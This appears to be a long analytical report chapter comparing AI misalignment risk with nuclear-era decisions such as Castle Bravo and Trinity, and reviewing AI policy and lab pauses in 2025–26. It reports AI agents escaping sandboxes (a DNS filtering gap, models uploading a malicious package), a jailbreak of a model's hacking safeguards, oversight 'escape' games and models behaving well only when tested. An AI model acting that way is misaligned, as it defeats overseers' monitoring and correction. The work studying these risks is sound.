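On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its Los Alamos designers expected about 6 megatons and got about 15. Ord bases his factor of three on a lower prediction of 5 megatons.

The bomb's fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium, and the tritium then fuses with deuterium. This releases 17.6 MeV of energy and a very fast neutron. Lithium-6 made up only about 40% of the lithium, and the designers treated the rest, lithium-7, as nearly inert.

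But a fast enough neutron also splits lithium-7 into helium and tritium and releases another neutron. The bomb therefore made much more tritium than expected. The extra fusion released more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel.

Bravo's designers could have calculated a safer upper limit on the yield without knowing much about lithium-7. If they had assumed that all the lithium produced tritium as readily as lithium-6, they would have expected very roughly 6 ÷ 0.4, or 15 megatons. This matches the actual yield partly by luck, because yield does not rise in strict proportion to tritium, but a pessimistic calculation would have warned them. The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition had made this kind of calculation by assuming that every collision led to fusion. Bravo's designers relied on a best estimate, which an overlooked process can throw off much more easily.

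The predictions could also be too high. Five weeks later, a bomb designed at Livermore produced only 110 kilotons instead of the expected 1 megaton. Two errors of this size in one series of tests suggest that the predicted ranges were too narrow.

Weather reports the night before Bravo showed winds at some heights turning towards inhabited islands, but the commanders went ahead. Fallout reached 82 people from Rongelap, some of whom were on a nearby atoll, as well as 157 people on Utirik and 28 American servicemen. It also fell on the 23 crew of the Japanese fishing boat *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September. The Rongelap islanders waited about two days for evacuation, and by then had received enough radiation to make many of them ill. Most of their small children later developed thyroid growths.

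The larger explosion made the fallout worse, but the physics error was only one of the failures. The Navy had evacuated the people of Rongelap before much smaller tests at Bikini in 1946, but the commanders did not evacuate them in 1954. The United States was not at war, though it feared falling behind the Soviet Union, which had tested a thermonuclear device the previous August. Waiting for better wind would have delayed the test by some days. The commanders greatly enlarged the danger zone for the remaining tests only after the accident.

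### Lock-in and withdrawal

The international relations scholar Matthew Rendall argued in 2026 that dangerous technologies can become locked in, or hard to give up even after people recognise the danger. When nuclear weapons were new, leaders disagreed about whether the weapons threatened humanity. Truman was only half persuaded, and Joseph Stalin apparently never considered the idea. By the time the threat was widely recognised, armed forces and alliances had come to depend on the weapons.

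Rendall adds that the bargain can look good to each generation. Nuclear weapons may make major wars less frequent while making the next one far worse. If deterrence has a 0.5% chance of failing each year, the chance that it fails during a leader's eight years in office is about 4%, and giving up the weapons might seem more dangerous. Over 500 years, the chance is about 92%. The people who benefit now leave most of the danger to later generations. Rendall thinks the same could happen with engineering the climate, and possibly with AI.

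This explains why a wartime weapon survived the war, but lock-in is a matter of degree. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to around 12,000. South Africa dismantled its six bombs as apartheid was ending. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain kept their weapons but agreed in 1963 to stop the dangerous practice of testing them in the atmosphere.

Emergency powers can be withdrawn. In 1973 a US Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933, and that some 470 laws gave the government special powers during an emergency. In 1976 Congress passed the National Emergencies Act, which ended the powers based on those emergencies on 14 September 1978, except those it listed. Officials had two years to prepare, and the powers could end without officials agreeing on each one.

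Public Law 85-804 was one of the listed exceptions, so its indemnity power survived the end of the emergency that had brought it into effect. Congress required the president to renew each later emergency every year or let it lapse. Renewal has become routine. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency during the 1979 Iran hostage crisis, and presidents were still renewing it more than four decades after the hostages came home.

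## How AI misalignment compares with atmospheric ignition

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if it became necessary. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the comments that 70 signatories had left by 28 July.

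Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought that American AI companies could probably agree among themselves to slow down, and that an arms race with China was the larger threat. Zhao wrote that the Manhattan Project's scientists thought they might ignite the atmosphere but "chose to run a test detonation anyways", and that competition with China could similarly lead to "terribly excessive safety risks". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) brought the comparison to a wider audience.

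In August a critic replied online that Trinity was not such a gamble, because the physicists had studied the possibility of ignition and ruled it out before the test. The critic is right about the danger but relies on LA-602, which came a year after Trinity, instead of the earlier wartime calculation. Zhao also named oxygen as the gas of concern, when the fear was about nitrogen.

The reply does not refute Zhao's main claim, that rivalry makes people take excessive risks. Trinity's fallout would have been a better example, because a diplomatic conference led Groves to refuse to postpone the test. The petition contains some evidence of pressure from rivalry. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, signed it but wrote that the United States should not slow down while its competitors advance.

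### Whether anyone can calculate the risk

The physicists of 1942 knew what to calculate and had a well-tested theory for calculating it, but nobody has a comparable theory of misalignment. Developers train an AI system by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its answers score well, and they have no accepted equation for predicting from the training what aims the system will end up with.

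Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on one part of the problem, how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. They had language models play four games in which a "Houdini" tries to escape oversight and a "Guard" tries to stop it. In one game the Houdini hides a flaw in a computer program and the Guard looks for it. In another the Houdini plays an AI system trying to break out of a fictional company. The researchers then gave each model an Elo rating, the measure of skill that chess players use. The Guard's chance of winning is

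P = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)),

where *G* and *H* are the two models' ratings at that game. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Houdini rated 400 points higher leaves it with about 9%.

Engels and colleagues also estimated how these ratings rise with a model's general ability, measured by a public ranking based on which answers people prefer. They then considered a Houdini 400 points above its overseer on that ranking, a gap at which people would prefer the Houdini's answer about ten times in eleven. Even with the best arrangement of intermediate overseers, they estimated that oversight would succeed 9.4% of the time in the escape game, 10.0% for hidden flaws and 13.5% in Mafia, a party game of bluffing. The estimate was 51.7% when the overseer judged a debate, where guessing would succeed half the time.

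These estimates describe games between models that are now well out of date. The researchers had told the Houdinis to deceive, many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a person, and acting out an escape is much easier than carrying one out. The estimates also differ more than fivefold between games, and nobody knows which game, if any, resembles the supervision of a superintelligence. Physicists did not have this problem with atmospheric ignition, because two nitrogen nuclei that collide at a given speed behave the same way in a laboratory as in the atmosphere.

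### Assuming the worst

The Los Alamos physicists lacked some measurements, so they assumed that every collision between nitrogen nuclei led to fusion. Researchers in *AI control* similarly assume that a system may be trying to defeat its safeguards, and they study whether the safeguards would hold anyway. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a proposal by Korbak and colleagues to use this approach in a *safety case*, a written argument that the safeguards are good enough to deploy a powerful system that might be misaligned. According to the paper, nobody has yet demonstrated such a case.

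A worst-case analysis is reassuring only if the worst case is acceptable. There was an upper limit on how fast nitrogen in the air could fuse, and even at that limit the reaction would have died out. An AI developer can assume the worst about a system's aims but also needs an upper limit on its abilities. Tests may provide that limit for a weak system, much as the Trinity bomb was too small and too cool to ignite the air however readily nitrogen fused. For a superintelligence, the worst case for both aims and abilities is disaster, and knowing that does not help estimate the actual risk.

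Assuming the worst could also be too pessimistic. In the hidden-flaw game, Houdinis gained more from general ability than Guards did, but only because their altered programs worked more often. Working flaws were no harder to spot when a more capable model had written them. Guards gained more in the other three games.

### One test or many

The Trinity test showed that a 21-kiloton bomb would not ignite the air, so a second bomb of that size raised no new question. Much larger hydrogen bombs reopened the question, and physicists had to measure and calculate again. AI developers face the same problem each time they build a more capable system, because good behaviour from a system that could do little harm is weak evidence of how one that could do great harm will behave.

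Engels and colleagues show how the risk would accumulate. If each new system has a probability *p* of permanently escaping human control, and a new one arrives every *τ* years, the chance that people are still in control after *t* years is

P(*t*) = (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*τ*).

The table uses this formula to find when the chance of having lost control reaches 50%, if developers produce two such systems a year.

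| Risk per system | Number of systems | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 3 |
| 1% | 69 | 34 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 346 |
| 3 in a million (Compton's limit) | 231,000 | 116,000 |

Producing one system a year instead of two would double the time. The formula assumes that every system is equally dangerous, which is unlikely. The risk per system could rise as systems become more capable, or fall if developers learn from each one.

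### Warning signs and concealment

If the atmosphere had begun to burn, nobody could have put it out, and the physicists of 1945 had no small, survivable ignition to learn from. Misalignment may give more warning, because developers can find and correct faults in weaker systems before building stronger ones. After OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training.

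But a fault can serve as a warning only if people can see it. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes concern that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour. People might also have no chance to correct the most serious failure. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment.

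Unlike nitrogen nuclei, an AI system might also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Its engineers designed the software to do this, but an AI system could learn similar behaviour if its training rewarded good behaviour mainly when someone was checking. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote in a comment on the petition that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

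The most important difference between the two dangers may be how much further testing reduces uncertainty. Each new measurement of nitrogen made physicists more certain about whether the air could ignite. If an AI system can recognise tests, one would expect a thousand good results whether it is well behaved or hiding its aims, so another thousand tests of the same kind would add little evidence.

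### Three in a million and 10%

On 9 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with the warning. His personal estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade was greater than 10% (Fortune, 2026), and he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low and is worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems build better AI systems.

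Other well-known estimates range from almost zero to near certainty. In the table, the physicist Max Tegmark's estimate comes from PC Gamer, and the others come from Axios and from Engels and colleagues.

| Person | Event | Probability | Multiple of Compton's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | People lose control of superintelligence | Negligible | Not stated |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills everyone within a decade | Over 10% | Over 33,000 |
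| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | AI causes human extinction | 10–20% | 33,000–67,000 |
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | 83,000 |
| Max Tegmark | Superintelligence threatens humanity | 90% | 300,000 |

The multiples are only a rough guide, because Compton named the highest risk he would accept from one project, whereas Hubinger estimated the risk from all developers' work over ten years. If a 10% risk were divided equally among 100 major systems, each would pose a risk of about 0.1%, still some 350 times Compton's limit. Engels and colleagues cite an American standard that the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core should be below 1 in 10,000 a year. That is about 0.1% over a decade, for a kind of accident that does not necessarily kill anyone.

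The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing a family of three and the driver. Any sensible passenger would refuse. A government in an emergency would object that it has more at stake than five minutes, and the jump might well be worth it if gunmen were chasing the taxi. But the driver asks the passengers first, whereas a government might not ask the people it puts at risk.

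### Why the estimates are judgments

Nobody derived these percentages the way physicists derived the safety factor. In an interview that Fortune reported, Hinton called his own figure a "wild guess", and he was referring to an AI takeover, which would not necessarily kill everyone. He thought most experts could agree only that the probability was very likely between 1% and 99%.

A single percentage can combine several guesses. Suppose one researcher gives a 50% chance that developers will build superintelligence within ten years, a 40% chance that it would be misaligned, and a 50% chance that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. Multiplying these gives 10%. A colleague who chooses 20%, 10% and 20% gets 0.4%, which is 25 times lower. No available experiment would show which estimate was closer, and neither researcher can check their forecast against a record of past extinctions.

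In 2025 Tegmark, a co-author of the oversight study, called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence, according to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. The history of Compton's own number shows how easily people can trust such a figure without good reason. Engels and colleagues give it as 3 in 100,000, ten times too high, and the news report gives it as 1 in 3 million, nine times too low. Both also say it was calculated, a claim Bethe and Kent rejected.

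### The case for scepticism

Sceptics can fairly object that writing a guess as a percentage does not make it a measurement. The State of AI makes this point about Hubinger's estimate and notes that some serious researchers put the risk near zero because they do not think the field is on a path to the systems Hubinger fears. Anthropic recruits people who take extinction seriously, so its staff are not a random sample of experts. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) mentions critics who suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract favourable regulation. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public when Hubinger spoke.

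The history of atmospheric ignition may be the sceptics' best argument. In the summer of 1942, Teller had a mechanism for ignition, but his calculation relied on unjustified assumptions. The Berkeley group might also have put the probability at 10% that week, because they had not yet worked through the problem. Bethe then examined the steps and found that ignition was very unlikely. AI researchers could still be at that early stage. Killing everyone on Earth would be extremely hard, many people would try to prevent it, and some step between a misaligned system and human extinction may turn out to be impossible.

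Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but argues that society should address more urgent harms first.

These are good reasons to distrust the 10% figure, but they do not bring the risk near Compton's limit. An estimate of "near zero" is also a judgment. Someone who gave Hubinger only a 1 in 100 chance of being right would still have to put the risk at 0.1% or more, over 300 times the limit. The suspicion about motives is also weaker than it looks, because Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic, and a company seeking investors gains little when a senior researcher announces that it has no plan for its central safety problem.

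### Nuclear analogies in policy

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks the government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and that a race gives it less time to do so.

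Gibbons does find one part of the analogy useful. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost as freely to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But a nuclear weapon does its damage when someone launches it, while Gibbons expects a released model to cause harm later, when people misuse it.

Misalignment differs from atmospheric ignition in where and when it could begin, which weakens the comparison. Groves and Oppenheimer chose one place and time for Trinity, and any ignition would have started there. After a company releases a model, customers may connect it to tools and give it tasks the company never tested. A safety case for misalignment would have to cover those conditions too.

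### A precedent for checking

Trinity is a poor precedent for gambling with human survival, because the chance of ignition was almost certainly far below any risk Compton would have refused. It supports neither a developer who claims that people once took a 10% risk of extinction and survived, nor a sceptic who claims that warnings of extinction turn out to be wrong. The fear of ignition faded because physicists had a theory that let them calculate the danger, and AI researchers have no such theory.

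Other parts of the bomb's history, such as Castle Bravo, are closer to a gamble. *Why would anyone build it?* (Tallarita, 2026) asks why the bomb's makers kept working on something they knew could wipe out humanity, and finds their reasons eerily similar to those AI developers give today. The bomb's makers knowingly accepted the danger of nuclear war, fought with bombs that worked as designed. No calculation could rule out such a war, because it depended on how people and governments would behave for decades afterwards. In that respect, nuclear war resembles misalignment more than ignition does.

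AI developers can still learn from how the Manhattan Project physicists checked the risk of atmospheric ignition. The physicists described how the disaster would happen, assumed the worst where they lacked measurements, and had a second reason for confidence in case the first was wrong. AI developers could copy this method and add the independent review that the Manhattan Project left out, but they should not expect an answer as quickly. According to Buck, Compton was prepared to stop work on the bomb if the risk proved too high. A developer following his example would have to hold back any system whose risk it could not show to be acceptably low.

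## What governments and AI developers did under pressure in 2025 and 2026

Most of the evidence on powerful AI comes from the United States, which feared losing its lead in AI and fought Iran but was in no danger of conquest. None comes from a state facing defeat. American officials told the military to accept more risk from AI, but the government also forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models. OpenAI twice paused training voluntarily.

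### The January 2026 memorandum

The clearest statement of a wartime attitude to AI risk is a six-page strategy from the US Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself. Pete Hegseth, the department's head, sent it to the Pentagon's leaders on 9 January 2026. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the strategy as one of three memoranda that together set an agenda for adopting AI at wartime speed.

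Hegseth called military AI a race and told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also told them to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war".

Hegseth decided in advance, for every project, which risk was greater. He gave no estimate of either risk, so nobody could use the memorandum to work out a break-even risk. An official who wanted to delay a dangerous system could not point to a limit it had exceeded, because the strategy does not set one.

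Hegseth did not define "alignment", and it is unclear what he meant by it. To AI researchers, imperfect alignment means misalignment. But elsewhere in the memorandum Hegseth used "aligned" and "aligns" for agreement with the president's AI plan and with his own directives, so he might have meant poor coordination between offices. Other officials have used the word for political agreement. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that one of its models had "alignment" with US interests, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

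The researchers' meaning fits the sentence best, because Hegseth was weighing one danger of military AI against another. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* also applies the phrase to AI systems. But he may have been thinking of models that make mistakes or refuse orders rather than models that escape control. The sentence is good evidence that he would tolerate unreliable systems, but weak evidence that he would tolerate a risk of extinction.

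### The waiver board

In the memorandum, Hegseth wanted to remove "blockers" to data sharing, security approvals, contracting, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification". Removing blockers to testing could mean doing tests faster or doing fewer of them. He then mentioned "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counted testing among the obstacles.

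He ordered a Barrier Removal Board to meet monthly, with the power to waive any requirement not set by statute, including the department's own rules. Those rules probably include a 2023 directive that requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons, though the deputy secretary could already waive that review in urgent cases. The board cannot waive laws such as the one requiring realistic tests of major weapons programmes before full production. The memorandum does not require the board to publish its waivers or to end them by a certain date.

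The board is also not very independent. Hegseth told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to set it up, and Michael also receives monthly reports on the AI projects. Those reports must measure how fast the projects deploy AI, but Hegseth did not ask for a count of accidents or failures. Michael has told the department to match the speed of private AI companies, according to the Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy*.

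These instructions cover three of the four ways of accepting more risk. Hegseth raised the threshold for acceptable risk without saying what the new threshold was, invited weaker evidence of safety, and gave a board the power to bypass officials who might refuse.

### Using existing models and building stronger ones

Hegseth wanted the military to be able to use the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. Developers normally finish their own safety tests before releasing a model, so the rule mainly limits the time for military checks. If a model had hidden aims, its ordinary customers would already be exposed to them.

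The military could still make such a model more dangerous by giving it more opportunities to do harm. One of Hegseth's seven leading projects would use AI agents to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Another project would give three million military and civilian staff access to AI models at every classification level.

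The Decoder, citing Business Insider, reports that daily users of the Pentagon's main AI platform rose from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. One Navy program reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. A military that delays adopting such tools therefore gives up substantial time savings, even if it is not losing a war.

Building a far more capable model would be a different risk, because nobody would have experience using it. The unclassified memorandum does not order this, and proposals for a national AI project go well beyond it. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Few outsiders could test such a model, but it would not necessarily be more capable than the public version.

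### The Navy's plan for wartime exceptions

In July 2026 the Navy adopted Hegseth's trade-off between slowness and imperfect alignment. Acting Secretary Hung Cao signed a seven-page AI strategy for the Navy and the Marine Corps. According to the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026), the strategy took effect immediately. Cao wrote that naval forces had defeated hundreds of drones and missiles from Iran and its allies that year.

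DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) quotes an instruction to create an AI War Council by the end of December 2026. Among other tasks, the council is to "pre-authorize wartime modifications" to the rules for sharing and classifying data and for deploying AI.

There is a good case for deciding such things before a war, when officials can think more carefully. Kent proposed deciding in advance for colliders, and the FDA did so with its two-month rule for vaccines. But the FDA specified the evidence it would demand, whereas the Navy's instruction is about which rules to relax, and it sets no conditions for using the exceptions and no date for ending them. Unless the council adds these, a commander could use an exception approved in 2026 for a much more powerful model several years later.

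The Navy also wants language models and agents to run aboard warships and keep working when an enemy cuts communications. The crew could still turn off a faulty system, but the developer and experts ashore could not monitor or correct it until communications returned. The Navy may have to give up that safeguard, because a system that failed whenever an enemy jammed communications would be of little use in battle.

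### The dispute with Anthropic

The January memorandum also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into the Pentagon's AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the appeals court's opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused two days later. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and Anthropic received the notice by email the next day. On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

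OpenAI soon agreed to run its models on classified networks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has similar red lines but relies on contractual and technical safeguards instead of firm policy demands. Meanwhile, the American military reportedly used Claude for target analysis and strike planning in the war against Iran.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude was a security risk (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the judges accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a danger. A military customer has reason to worry about a supplier that could change its tools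 during a war, but a developer's ability to correct its models also protects against misalignment, so removing that ability may increase the risk of misalignment.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motives, and that he had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also cited a California federal court's ruling in its favour on a parallel designation under a different law. Its main warning was that American companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

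In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, not whether Claude might escape control, but it is still the best evidence of what happens to an AI developer that refuses a Pentagon condition. Hegseth replaced Anthropic instead of using the Defense Production Act to compel it. Refusing hurt the company but came nowhere near ruining it, since investors valued it at $965 billion in May, two months after the designation. The military still had access to powerful AI because a rival was ready to supply it.

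### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the summer of 2026, the US government and OpenAI also took several steps that slowed AI down.

| Step | Who decided | Main reason | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | US Commerce Department | A reported way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking | 18 days of restrictions, then more false alarms from a stricter filter |
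| OpenAI limits the first release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI, under government pressure | Government security concerns | Fewer customers at first |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, announced 18 August | OpenAI | The Hugging Face break-in and a new model's hacking ability | "Great cost and delays", with no published figure |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | An agent in training reached the internet | One abandoned training run and further delay |

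Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found that they could word requests to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use one.

The administration first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the models voluntarily, an official told Axios. On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department's export control office ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used export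 law to get around the lack of a licensing law. The official who spoke to Axios said that Fable 5 should stay locked down until the government had strengthened the defences of its national security agencies.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow gap in the safeguards did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company later tested other models on the same tasks, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same attack demonstration. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but the government's own testers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The danger that prompted the order was therefore probably small.

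On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing.

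No published figure shows how much revenue Anthropic lost. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order might make OpenAI hesitate before its next release for fear of losing billions. In October, Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

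Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials were concerned about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. They were not feuding with OpenAI but still pressed it to limit GPT-5.6, which suggests that dislike was not their only motive. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. The government was evidently willing to accept some of that risk in peacetime.

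But the US government was worried about hostile people misusing the models, not about models pursuing their own aims. Both the June order and the January memorandum make sense for a government that wants to have the strongest AI and keep it from its enemies. Zhou Hongyi, who founded and leads the Chinese cybersecurity company Qihoo 360, went further, saying that Washington wanted an "absolute monopoly" on such abilities. As a competitor, he is not a neutral judge, but the decision to restore Mythos 5 to American organisations first is consistent with his claim. So the withdrawal is weak evidence that the same officials would stop a misaligned system that seemed to give their side an advantage.

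In August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for reviewing advanced models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) points out that outsiders do not know which models it covers. This will make it difficult for them to tell whether the government relaxes its standards in a future emergency.

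### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI decided on its first pause itself, but its Preparedness Framework, an internal safety policy, already committed it to pausing development of a model that reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased model called Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the evidence as preliminary.

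For two weeks OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned training run remained on hold afterwards. The company also expanded its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. The new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. Without it, OpenAI could do about a fifth more of that work on the same computers, which is a rough guide to what a sponsor in a hurry might gain by dropping the safeguard.

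OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, did not follow. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so OpenAI was giving up time while investors were watching closely.

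The second pause followed a less serious incident. On 20 September an agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and reached a public chatbot. The Chinese newspaper report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) adds that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

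The model reached the live internet, which OpenAI's safety case had assumed it could not do. Monitoring detected this, as the safety case had assumed it would. OpenAI stopped the affected run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed and tested the restrictions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the end of the pause to 1 October.

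After a safety argument failed in one training run, OpenAI stopped that run and the other work that depended on the argument. This was a sensible response to model error. The company did not restart the run and planned to train again with more measures against misaligned behaviour. ChatGPT and its other public services continued as usual. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the company's second pause in three months.

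Anthropic had similar incidents. According to the Chinese report, it reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had escaped a misconfigured test environment. The models reached real servers, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training in some environments.

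These decisions are the best evidence that AI developers can sometimes stop despite competition. They also concern misalignment more directly than the June withdrawal does, because OpenAI's agent had broken a restriction without anyone asking it to. But OpenAI stopped for days or weeks, after failures it could see. It decided for itself when to resume, and no government was telling it that people would die if it waited.

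### China

There is little evidence from China. Georgetown University researchers studied thousands of public procurement requests from the Chinese army, according to The Decoder. The requests cover AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, tracking ships, finding targets and producing disinformation with deepfakes. They show broad military interest in AI, but not how much testing the army will require or what risk it will accept.

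China's public rules are stricter than the American ones in some respects. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and services that could influence public opinion have required a security assessment. The James Madison Institute, an American advocacy group, calls the government's power over such products a veto. But the 2023 measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they are not evidence of how the army treats it.

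In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is not a treaty and includes no way to check compliance. Still, it suggests that rivals can recognise a risk neither wants to take, even while both try to adopt military AI quickly.

### Ukraine

Ukraine has been fighting for its survival since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, so it is the closest example of a state using AI under threat of defeat. Russian jamming often cuts the link between a Ukrainian drone and its pilot. Ukrainian companies have therefore added software that locks onto a target and steers the drone through the last part of its flight. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful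 attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%.

A person normally still chooses the target, but in 2023 New Scientist reported that Ukrainian drones had begun to find and attack targets without human help. In July 2025 Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology group, invited foreign companies to have their weapons tested at the front. Manufacturers can learn from real attacks within weeks instead of waiting for long trials at a test range.

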